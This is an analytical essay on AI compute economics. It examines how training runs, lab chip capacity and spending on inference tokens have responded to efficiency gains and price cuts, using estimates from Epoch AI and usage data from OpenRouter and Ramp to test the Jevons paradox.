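Training runs for language models also grew as efficiency improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total among the five largest. Growth of that size takes a little under six years at 5x a year. If efficiency improved 3x a year over the same period, a lab with a fixed capability target could have cut its training runs to about 1/500 of their original size.

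Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth, because training costs have also risen 3.5x a year. In the earlier model, if nothing else changes, a buyer with an elasticity below 1 spends less when effective compute gets cheaper. Rising spending is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed capability need than rising operation counts.

However, the largest runs did not always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3x its training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have increased training compute more than 50-fold over that period. Bigger runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. For a while, the leading labs improved their best products with only modest increases in the size of the final run.

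### How researchers estimate a run's compute

When a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of text it learned from, outsiders can calculate how many operations its training took. For a language model, the usual rule is six operations per parameter per training token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters that process each token.

If the developer describes only its hardware, researchers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs. One of its examples is an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

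Researchers sometimes have to estimate a closed model's training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. This method is poorly suited to studying the effects of efficiency, because when a better training technique raises a model's scores, the compute estimate can rise even if the lab used no more compute. Epoch AI tries to limit the error by comparing models of similar efficiency, and it advises against using such estimates to study how compute affects scores.

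Other estimates for closed models depend on a chain of judgements. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, took about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It guesses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about as much compute as GPT-4, and reasons that Opus 4 almost certainly used more because it is a larger model. This is sensible, but the estimate assumes that Anthropic scaled up, so it can't be used as evidence that Anthropic did.

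Epoch AI allows for an error of about 3x in either direction in its most reliable figures and 31x in its speculative ones, which include its estimate for GPT-4. At the trend rate, compute takes more than two years to grow by a factor of 31. Epoch AI cautioned in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the 5x trend is better established for the years before reasoning models than since.

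Researchers also have to decide whether a model's compute total should include the compute that went into any larger model that generated its training data. The same choice affects reported savings from distillation.

### The smaller run behind GPT-5

Earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times the training compute of the previous generation. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February.

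Epoch AI attributes the fall to a change in post-training, the further training a model gets after pre-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Labs then found ways to train models to reason, which made extra post-training compute much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

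In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training are enough, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. GPT-4.5's actual training run probably cost more, since Epoch AI thinks it cost only somewhat less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. The tenfold saving in pre-training is also rough and varies with the test used to measure performance.

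OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI gives two reasons why it probably didn't. First, the methods were immature, and scaling them up required practice material that OpenAI didn't yet have and many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model. Second, OpenAI was short of time, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

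Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work, at the start of 2025. Under the old pattern, GPT-5 would have required 10^27 FLOP, occupying at least 200,000 of those GPUs for months. He thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed the chips to serve users and run experiments. He also calculated that a hundredfold increase in training compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic.

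On this account, OpenAI did a smaller training run because it couldn't yet make good use of a larger one. The account comes from outsiders, though. A rival explanation, closer to the fixed-need view, is that OpenAI wanted a smaller model because it would cost less to run for hundreds of millions of people. Epoch AI accepts that this may have played a part, but points out that OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheaper one.

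OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, which is the best evidence that it wasn't trying to save compute. The smaller final training run saved a few hundred million dollars at most, far less than that increase.

Both totals come from press reports of OpenAI's finances, and the 2024 figure also depends on a guess about how many years some research costs were spread over. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported $3 billion for training plus $1 billion as one year's share of those research costs. Assuming they were spread over two years gives a 2024 total of $5 billion. Assuming four years would raise it to $7 billion and halve the increase.

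Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. It cited an estimate that labs could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in its example would reach $200 million after eight months, and the total would be above its starting point. Once post-training made up most of the bill, tripling post-training would cost nearly as much as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It added that shortages of good text and of practice environments for reinforcement learning, among other obstacles, could prevent this.

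### The forecast for GPT-6

The forecast was almost certainly right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said the model came from its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI has not published the number of operations used in the run. Its president, Greg Brockman, declined to discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

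PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Nvidia's chief executive identified the chips in Astra's cluster as Grace Blackwell models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each of these as about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster had the computing power of at least 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. By this rough comparison, Astra's cluster could have done all of that work in 14 to 66 days at equal utilisation.

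Astra's run probably lasted longer than that. *GPT 6*, a commentator's page of model details, dates its pre-training to roughly January to July 2026, but OpenAI has not confirmed those dates. Three to six months on this cluster would provide about three to six times as much compute as the middle of the range for GPT-4.5. At 30–50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the run would use between 6 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

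The calculation assumes that all the chips worked on Astra throughout. It also assumes that the whole run used the chips as efficiently as pre-training, although reinforcement learning usually gets less out of each chip. For the export-market chips used by Chinese labs, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation in pre-training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have offset some of this shortfall by using lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second.

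If the estimate is about right, OpenAI resumed scaling but hasn't caught up with the old trend. At 5x a year, training compute would have grown 11-fold in the eighteen months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and Astra. A run in the upper part of the range would still have come earlier than You expected, since he didn't foresee a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

OpenAI used only part of this compute to make the model more capable. Brockman said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but did not say what share. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. A lab that needs more compute to make a powerful model behave acceptably will buy more chips, even if customers pay nothing extra for that work.

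### Runs at other labs

The largest training runs with public estimates come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, the most in its published summary. Astra may well have used more than Grok 4.

xAI isn't a good example of a lab reinvesting its efficiency gains. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and Transformer reports that some observers think it lacked better methods that other labs had developed. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, said xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. If they are right, one of the biggest increases in training compute came from a lab with money and chips but relatively weak methods, so efficiency can't have been the main reason for it.

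Anthropic and Google don't disclose their training compute, so any figure for Claude Mythos, Claude Fable or the newest Gemini models is an outsider's guess. Even for the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI had to combine test scores with partial hardware details to estimate training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total number of chips each company uses is a better guide to its demand for compute than the size of any one training run.

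DeepSeek followed V3 with a better model, R1, within weeks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and guesses that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took ten times as much. DeepSeek therefore used its efficiency gains to approach the frontier on a small budget, rather than to make a cheaper version of the model it already had.

The later evidence covers Chinese developers as a group. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. American runs were growing fast, so the largest Chinese runs must have grown almost as fast. One would expect slower growth if other Chinese developers had concluded from DeepSeek's methods that they had enough compute. The trend is weak evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot individually, because a few large runs at other companies could account for it.

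A direct check would compare the training compute of DeepSeek's V4 with that of V3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with K2.5. Growth would be easy to interpret, but a run that stayed the same size could mean that the developer didn't want more compute or that it couldn't get more, because US export controls limit both companies' access to chips. Moonshot also designed K3 for long agent tasks, which shifts some of the extra compute from training the model to running it.

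### Why better methods can shorten a run

Final training runs use more compute than they used to, partly because they last longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and that longer runs have contributed about a third of total scaling since 2018. Rapid efficiency gains eventually discourage longer runs, because a lab that waits can start with better methods and chips.

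Suppose a lab wants the best model it can have on a fixed date, and its methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g. The run lasts L years and uses whatever was available when it began. The effective compute it delivers is then proportional to

L·e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate.

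If algorithms improved 10x a year, the best length for a training run would fall to 4.6 months. On the same cluster, the run would use little more than half as much compute, even though the lab wanted as much capability as it could get. The lab could use the remaining months for experiments or another model. A smaller final run is therefore weak evidence of a fixed capability need unless the lab's total compute also falls.

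Labs can loosen this limit by adding new chips or changing some of their methods during a run. Epoch AI expected run lengths to reach the limit around 2027, plausibly between 2025 and 2029. After that, labs would have to make runs larger mainly by using more or better chips.

### From one run to the whole lab

Final training runs took up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so even a large change in their size barely affects the total.

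Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. Denain and Wu checked this against the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai and found mixed results. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final runs than OpenAI did, but without its video models that share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Final runs account for a larger share of operations performed than of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

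OpenAI's total capacity grew much faster than its flagship runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed into H100-equivalents:

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

OpenAI's computing capacity rose 17-fold while its electrical power rose about ninefold, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The capacity estimate for the end of 2025 is fairly secure, because Epoch AI also estimated it from OpenAI's cloud bills and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of the estimate based on power.

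Some of the new capacity went to serving users, so research compute grew more slowly than total capacity. OpenAI spent nearly three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Applying those shares to year-end capacity gives about 280,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2024 and 870,000 a year later. OpenAI's research compute therefore roughly tripled in the year its flagship training run shrank.

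That growth doesn't show that OpenAI will always reuse the compute it saves. Reasoning methods were new in 2025, and much of the extra compute may have gone into learning how to use them. A lab could cut back once it had learned this, but OpenAI followed its year of experiments with its largest run yet, for its next flagship model.

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for the other leading labs at the end of 2025:

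| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how they divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing advertisements. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reasons to make a competitor look small, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error.

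Anthropic's capacity appears to have grown even faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's central estimates rise more than fivefold, from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, so serving customers can't explain all of that growth.

The expansion continued in 2026. Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. At that level, its research spending would grow unless research fell from half of its compute budget to about a sixth.

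### Whether efficiency caused the spending

These figures rule out a simple cap on compute so far. If labs had wanted a fixed amount of effective compute, their training runs and research budgets would have shrunk as efficiency improved, and neither shrank for long. But labs might have bought as many chips, or more, if their methods had never improved.

A naive reading of the trends implies a high elasticity. Training compute grew 5x a year while spending on it grew 3.5x, so the price of a unit of compute fell by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Efficiency also improved 3x a year, so the price of effective compute fell by a factor of about 4.3. If that fall in price alone caused spending to grow 3.5x, the elasticity would be about 1.9, close to the row of the earlier table in which value triples with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

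Labs also gained customers and investors during those years, and either could have raised spending at any given price. In the earlier model, this appears as growth in k, the size of the market. The same trends are compatible with very different elasticities, depending on how fast the market grew for other reasons:

| Elasticity | Yearly growth in the market needed to match the trends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15x |
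| 0.5 | 7.2x |
| 1 | 3.5x |
| 1.5 | 1.7x |
| 1.9 | almost none |

Some of the other figures are plausible, but fifteenfold growth every year is not. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. If training budgets followed revenue, an elasticity of 1 or somewhat less could fit. But revenue grew partly because the models improved, and the models improved partly because of efficiency gains. Treating all revenue growth as an outside cause would hide part of the effect the calculation is meant to find.

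Private investment in AI start-ups also rose, from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, according to figures cited by Hernandez and Brown. Investors might have paid for larger training runs because models were getting more efficient, because revenue was rising, or because they feared missing a large market.

The new training method also makes this episode harder to interpret. Reasoning models could do work that earlier models couldn't, and they gave labs a new way to turn compute into capability. A lab might have increased its budget in 2025 because of those new possibilities, even if the method had saved nothing on pre-training. We therefore can't tell from this episode how labs would respond to an ordinary efficiency gain that only cut the cost of training.

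Spending on compute also improves efficiency. Labs use large amounts of compute to find out which training recipes work, and some efficiency gains appear only in large runs. Spending and efficiency would therefore rise together even if labs ignored efficiency when they set their budgets.

### A better comparison

A stronger test would compare two kinds of model at the same company when a new method makes only one kind more efficient. Funding and chip prices would be the same for both, so their effects would largely cancel out. If the method gives that kind an efficiency gain of G, the earlier formula implies that its compute should grow by an extra factor of G^(ε−1) relative to the other kind.

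Suppose a method makes language models 4x as efficient but does nothing for video models. Over the next two years, a company triples its compute for language models and doubles it for video. The ratio of these growth factors is 1.5, which gives an elasticity of about 1.3. If both had doubled, the elasticity would be 1. If compute for language models had grown more slowly than compute for video, the elasticity would be below 1, even if the company was buying more chips for both.

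The comparison would have to include experiments as well as final runs, and separate research from serving users. There would also have to be reason to think that demand for the two products was otherwise growing at the same rate. A sudden efficiency gain would be most useful, because the company's budget from the month before would show how much compute it had planned to buy without the gain.

Meta comes close to such a case because it uses many chips both for frontier models and for recommending posts and advertisements. By outside estimates, the split was about even in mid-2025, and Epoch AI thinks it may since have moved towards frontier models. But Meta had also decided to catch up with its rivals and promised its new lab more compute than almost anyone else had. Its recommendation systems also use the Transformer design, so a better method for language models may have improved them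 as well.

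## How users respond when AI gets cheaper

Labs train larger models because they expect customers to pay for them. Customers' spending on inference is a test of that expectation. The prices they paid for inference fell sharply in 2026, so if users needed a fixed amount of AI, their bills should have fallen too.

Usage records are easy to misread, however, because tokens, dollars, compute and completed tasks can all change by different amounts.

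### Four measures of use

Suppose a company uses an AI model to answer customers' emails, and the price of a token falls by three-quarters. The company starts answering 60% more emails this way. It also lets the model reason for longer, so each email takes 2.5 times as many tokens. Token use quadruples and the bill stays the same. The effect on compute depends on why the price fell:

| Change after the price cut | Each token needs a quarter of the compute | The seller accepts a lower profit |
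|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Tokens | 4x | 4x |
| Dollars | 1x | 1x |
| Compute | 1x | 4x |

A chip owner cares about the last row, but most public data cover only tokens and dollars.

Token counts are a poor measure of how much work gets done. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which produced 218 million tokens on a standard set of tests at its highest effort setting and about a tenth as many at its lowest. A customer who switches from the lowest setting to the highest can use about ten times as many tokens on the same tasks.

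Tokens also differ in how much computing they take. An agent resends the same instructions and documents to the model at each step, and the provider can reuse stored results instead of processing them again. Tunguz puts the discount on these "cached" tokens at up to 90%. If a company switches from single, uncached questions to an agent with 90% of its tokens cached at that discount, its average price per token falls by 81%, even though no seller has cut prices. In Phillips (2026), *The AI boom has a new complication*, a co-founder of OpenRouter names longer agent sessions as one reason average token prices fell in 2026.

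### Why revenue can stay flat while use soars

At an elasticity of 1, a tenfold fall in price brings a tenfold rise in tokens and no extra revenue. Dubach imagines a bank with $2 million approved for AI contract review. When its supplier cuts prices tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but the manager would struggle to justify a bigger budget for a product that has become cheaper. The supplier could then report tenfold growth in use while still earning $2 million.

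Small differences in elasticity around 1 have a large effect on sellers' revenue. After a tenfold price fall, an elasticity of 0.8 gives 6.3 times as many tokens and 37% less revenue, while an elasticity of 1.2 gives 16 times as many tokens and 58% more revenue. Rapid growth in token volume therefore doesn't show whether revenue is rising.

The largest published figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, 330 times as many as in May 2024. But that total covers all its products, including many that people use for free, so we can't use it to work out what users would pay for more.

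### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 were close to an experiment. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, on 9 July. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. With both reductions, Luna cost 10% of its original price and Terra 40%, while Sol stayed at full price.

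OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discounts with use between 8 and 26 July. The last two columns below follow from its figures:

| Model | Price from 30 July | Tokens | Customers' spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% of original | 13.8x | 1.4x | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% of original | 5.6x | 2.2x | 1.9 |
| Sol | unchanged | 1.1x | 1.1x | |

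Dividing Terra's and Luna's growth by Sol's, to remove growth common to all three models, lowers Terra's elasticity to 1.8 and leaves Luna's at 1.1. Adjusting for the first three days, when the discount on Terra and Luna was only 50%, raises both elasticities slightly.

These are large responses, but customers spent only about 40% more on Luna while receiving nearly fourteen times as many tokens. Unless Luna had become much cheaper to run, OpenAI needed nearly fourteen times as many chips to serve it. Tunguz thought the 80% price cut could reflect either a push for market share or a breakthrough that lowered costs.

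The elasticities also describe two products, which can grow by taking customers from rivals. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other labs lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the gain came from other labs. If every lab had cut prices at once, none could have gained customers this way, and the response would have been smaller.

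How much smaller is hard to tell, because shares add up to 100%, so when one model's share rises, other models' shares must fall even if all of its extra tokens are new. Most other labs' token volumes rose during the discounts, although Anthropic's did not. Luna's elasticity drops below 1 if more than about 30% of its extra tokens replaced tokens that customers would have bought elsewhere, so its discount could easily have reduced what customers spent on AI overall. For Terra, the threshold is about two-thirds.

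Another problem is that Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and use of a new model often grows for a while at any price. Later use suggests that this mattered. When OpenRouter's discount ended, both models doubled in price because only OpenAI's own cuts remained. At the elasticities in the table, use should have fallen by more than half, but over the next six days it averaged 38% more than during the discounts. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, so those who remained must have been unusually large. Some had probably built products around the models by then, and that kind of use can continue after the temporary price cut that started it ends.

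### Estimates from usage records

Researchers have also tried to measure the elasticity from ordinary price changes. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a thesis at New York University's Stern School of Business, used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026. This was difficult because sellers rarely changed a model's price after releasing it. Such changes made up only 0.02% of all the price variation in the data.

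Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers, which gave 20 products whose average prices changed more. Prices may respond to demand as well as affect it, so he used the number and quality of competing models to predict each product's price, and then related sales to the predicted price. This works only if competitors affect a product's sales solely through its price and its position among similar models.

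The average elasticity was 0.78, but that depends on Lisk's guess that the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter's. If it was 1.5 times as large, the elasticity rises to 1.10, which would mean that price cuts raise revenue instead of lowering it.

Pricing incentives also suggest that 0.78 may be too low. If a product's elasticity is below 1, its seller can raise the price, earn more revenue and serve fewer tokens. A lab that wanted to maximize profit would keep raising the price until the elasticity was above 1. Labs may have kept prices lower to win users, or the estimate may be wrong.

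Lisk's more secure finding is that users switch more readily between models in the same group, open-weight or proprietary, than between groups. When one product's price rose by 1%, use of other products in its group rose by an average of 0.126%, while use of products in the other group rose by 0.008%. The data end in February 2026, before open-weight models accounted for most of the volume on Vercel's gateway, so users may now switch between the groups more readily than these figures suggest.

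The thesis can't show whether cheaper AI enlarges the market, because it fixes OpenRouter's share of the market at one half in every week. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) addressed that question more directly in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their preliminary short-run elasticities are "just above one", which they think leaves limited scope for a Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price fall would raise spending by 26%. Long-run elasticities are often larger, as they are for driving.

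Tunguz (2025), summarizing OpenRouter's 2025 study of its own users, describes price elasticity as weak because customers did not fully switch to cheaper models even when the differences in cost were very large. But expensive models are usually better. If customers pay more for quality, they will look indifferent to price in a comparison between models, even if they would respond strongly to a price cut on the model they already use.

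### Why some published elasticities are too high

Some estimates are much larger. Tunguz reported in November 2026 that a 1% price drop brings 4.3% more tokens on Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, and 6.8% more on OpenRouter. On Ramp, token volume had grown 11.1x while the average price fell 43%. Dividing the logarithm of the first change by the logarithm of the second gives 4.3.

The figures aren't quite consistent. Tunguz also reports that spending on Ramp grew 4.7x, which implies that the price fell 58%, since token use grew 11.1x. With that price drop, the same method gives 2.8 instead of 4.3. For OpenRouter, where he reports 50x for volume and 21x for spending, it gives 4.5 instead of 6.8.

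Treating all the growth as a response to price is a bigger mistake, because over the same period models got better, coding agents became reliable, and companies bought AI for the first time. If the true elasticity on Ramp was 1, the lower price accounts for a 2.4-fold rise in tokens and the other changes account for the remaining 4.7-fold rise. If it was 0.5, the other changes account for a 7.2-fold rise. The totals are equally consistent with either elasticity.

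The same caution applies to a comparison by the consulting firm Bain, which *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites as support for the Jevons paradox. Token prices halved during 2025 while consumption grew 450%. The simple method gives an elasticity of 2.5, but Bain says that companies upgraded to better models and gave them harder tasks.

OpenRouter's published measure of price elasticity has changed too quickly to reflect a stable habit among its customers. EconoTimes reports that it was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. The drop more likely reflects slower growth from other causes than a nearly fivefold fall in developers' sensitivity to price in half a year. Small price changes can also distort the measure. If use grows 32% in a quarter when prices happen to fall 5%, the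 simple method gives an elasticity of 5.4.

### The flattening of autumn 2026

In June 2026, rising AI bills were usually attributed to cheaper tokens, but an index used to measure the rise may track prices rather than spending. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the rise the Jevons paradox in action, and Rogelberg cited the index, from the AI price tracker Silicon Data, to report that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Phillips, however, describes the index as the average price customers pay per million tokens. If he is right, it rose because customers were moving to more expensive models, which is good for the labs but isn't evidence that lower prices increase spending.

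The index peaked at $2.07 in late May and had fallen below $1 by October. According to *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Slok was by then warning that the supposedly unlimited demand for compute might exist only when compute is almost free.

The argument began with data from Ramp, whose AI Index tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending among the heaviest spenders peaked in July. *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估*, by the Chinese column 资本记事 (2026), reports that token spending rose 42% in July but only 1.5% in August and September combined. Token use kept growing, and Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that this was the first time he had seen use rise while spending held flat.

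Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending on Ramp rose 1.65% in October while the average token price fell 21%, which implies about 29% more tokens. OpenRouter's data look similar. Token use there rose 39% in the four weeks to mid-November while spending stayed flat, which implies that the average price fell 28%.

An elasticity of about 1 would produce both results. OpenRouter's elasticity is still above 1, although Kedrosky (2026) writes in *Chart of the Day* that it is falling ever closer to zero. With an elasticity of zero, customers would have bought no extra tokens and cut their spending by 28%.

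The plateau may already have ended on Ramp. 资本记事 reports that in the data up to 15 November, token spending rose 12% from the previous period and use rose 27%. The simple method gives an elasticity of 1.9, up from 1.1 for October. One month of this data isn't enough to support a conclusion either way.

Neither source covers the whole market. According to EconoTimes, OpenRouter's paid figures omit subscriptions, purchases made directly from labs, free models, resellers and customers who bring their own access keys. Corporate card data miss many large contracts, as well as purchases through cloud marketplaces, which Tunguz says account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

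These gaps can change the result. Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October, but Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by about 14% between late September and the end of October. Most of its growth that month must have come from customers or contracts outside Ramp's data. For OpenAI, Ramp's 2.1% growth in October fits better with the company's flat run rate. Ramp's data are good evidence of a slowdown among the American firms that pay through it, many of them start-ups, but not that worldwide spending on tokens had stopped growing.

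### What price cuts cost Anthropic

Anthropic said in its prospectus that price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, according to 资本记事 and SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. If that figure is for the third quarter, revenue would have grown 52% without the cuts, rather than 47%.

The $600 million could be the price cut multiplied by the volume sold, which ignores any extra sales that the lower price attracted. Or it could be how much less the company earned than it estimates it would have at the old prices, with the customers it would have had then. Only the second kind of loss would show that demand had an elasticity below 1.

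If Anthropic used the simpler calculation, official price cuts account for little of the fall in token prices. A loss of $600 million on $17 billion of sales means that the cuts lowered average prices by about 3% over the quarter. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Ramp's customers were paying 22% less per Anthropic token in early September than on 1 August. The cuts came partway through the quarter, which explains some of the difference. The rest would have to come from customers choosing cheaper models, using more cached tokens or negotiating discounts.

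### Why spending might have stalled

Comparing token growth with the fall in average prices doesn't measure how customers respond to prices if the average fell because they switched models. If a company that uses a single model moves half its work to another that costs a tenth as much, and its token use stays the same, its average price and its bill both fall by 45%. The comparison would suggest an elasticity of zero, even though neither model's price changed.

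Much of the stall on Ramp seems to have come from such changes. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were making cheaper models the default for their employees. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp paid for open-weight or Chinese models, so most of the shift was to the labs' own mid-priced models, such as Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Kharazian (2026) adds in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that some new models need fewer tokens for the same job. These changes all reduce compute as well as spending.

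A company can move the same work to a cheaper model only once, so these savings slow spending for a time and then run out. They would recur if each new generation of mid-priced models became good enough for another part of the company's work.

Budget limits would produce a similar stall. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year and later capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Rogelberg. Once spending reaches such a cap, token use rises exactly as fast as prices fall, which is very close to what Ramp recorded in October and OpenRouter in November. Many companies set budgets once a year, so spending should jump in early 2027 if budgets were the main constraint. But a cap can't explain why Ramp's heaviest spenders, who were looking for savings, cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

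Of the possible explanations, satiation would be the most serious for the labs, because it would mean that companies had run out of tasks worth giving to AI. Rapid growth in token use doesn't rule this out, since agents keep using more tokens per task. A count of completed tasks would show whether demand is still growing, but neither Ramp nor OpenRouter publishes one.

*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) uses about six weeks of OpenRouter data. About 80% of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to those priced at $5 or more. This suggests that most work on OpenRouter doesn't need an expensive model, but token shares understate the expensive models' share of spending. If the cheap models averaged 20 cents per million tokens and the expensive ones $5, both groups would bring in about the same revenue.

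Other data also suggest that demand for frontier models is not satiated. Their share of spending on Ramp rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October, even though prices were falling and cheaper models were improving. 许 reports that Goldman Sachs estimated in September that total token demand had grown about 18-fold since December, and demand for frontier models half as fast. Frontier models therefore lost share of token demand, but demand for them still grew rapidly.

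The remaining possibility is a pause between one major use and the next. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but they were spending less than in the summer. Customer support rose from 0.8% of that spending in June to 13.3% in October. If the spending that Ramp can classify grew in line with the total, support teams were the main source of new spending, accounting for about two-fifths of all growth since June.

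Automating customer support may not add much demand for the most expensive models. Kharazian expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models, and doubts that their spending alone could give OpenAI and Anthropic another large increase in revenue. Support could still use a lot of compute if companies automate enough conversations, but each conversation would need far less than a long coding job on a frontier model.

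## When slower demand leaves equipment stranded

AI companies order chips and data centres long before they know how much computing power customers will want. In the spring of 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the largest leases run for four or five years. If customers' needs stopped growing, chips already ordered would keep arriving.

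Computing capacity would keep growing for a while even if annual chip sales stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that this total tripled during the year, which means roughly 13 million were sold in 2025. Another year of the same sales would increase the total by two-thirds.

Suppose a company has 100 chips, all busy. Over a year its capacity grows 3.4x, while better methods cut the compute needed for each task to a third. If the workload stays the same, it needs 33 chips' worth of capacity out of 340, or about a tenth. To use all of that capacity, customers would have to request about ten times as much work.

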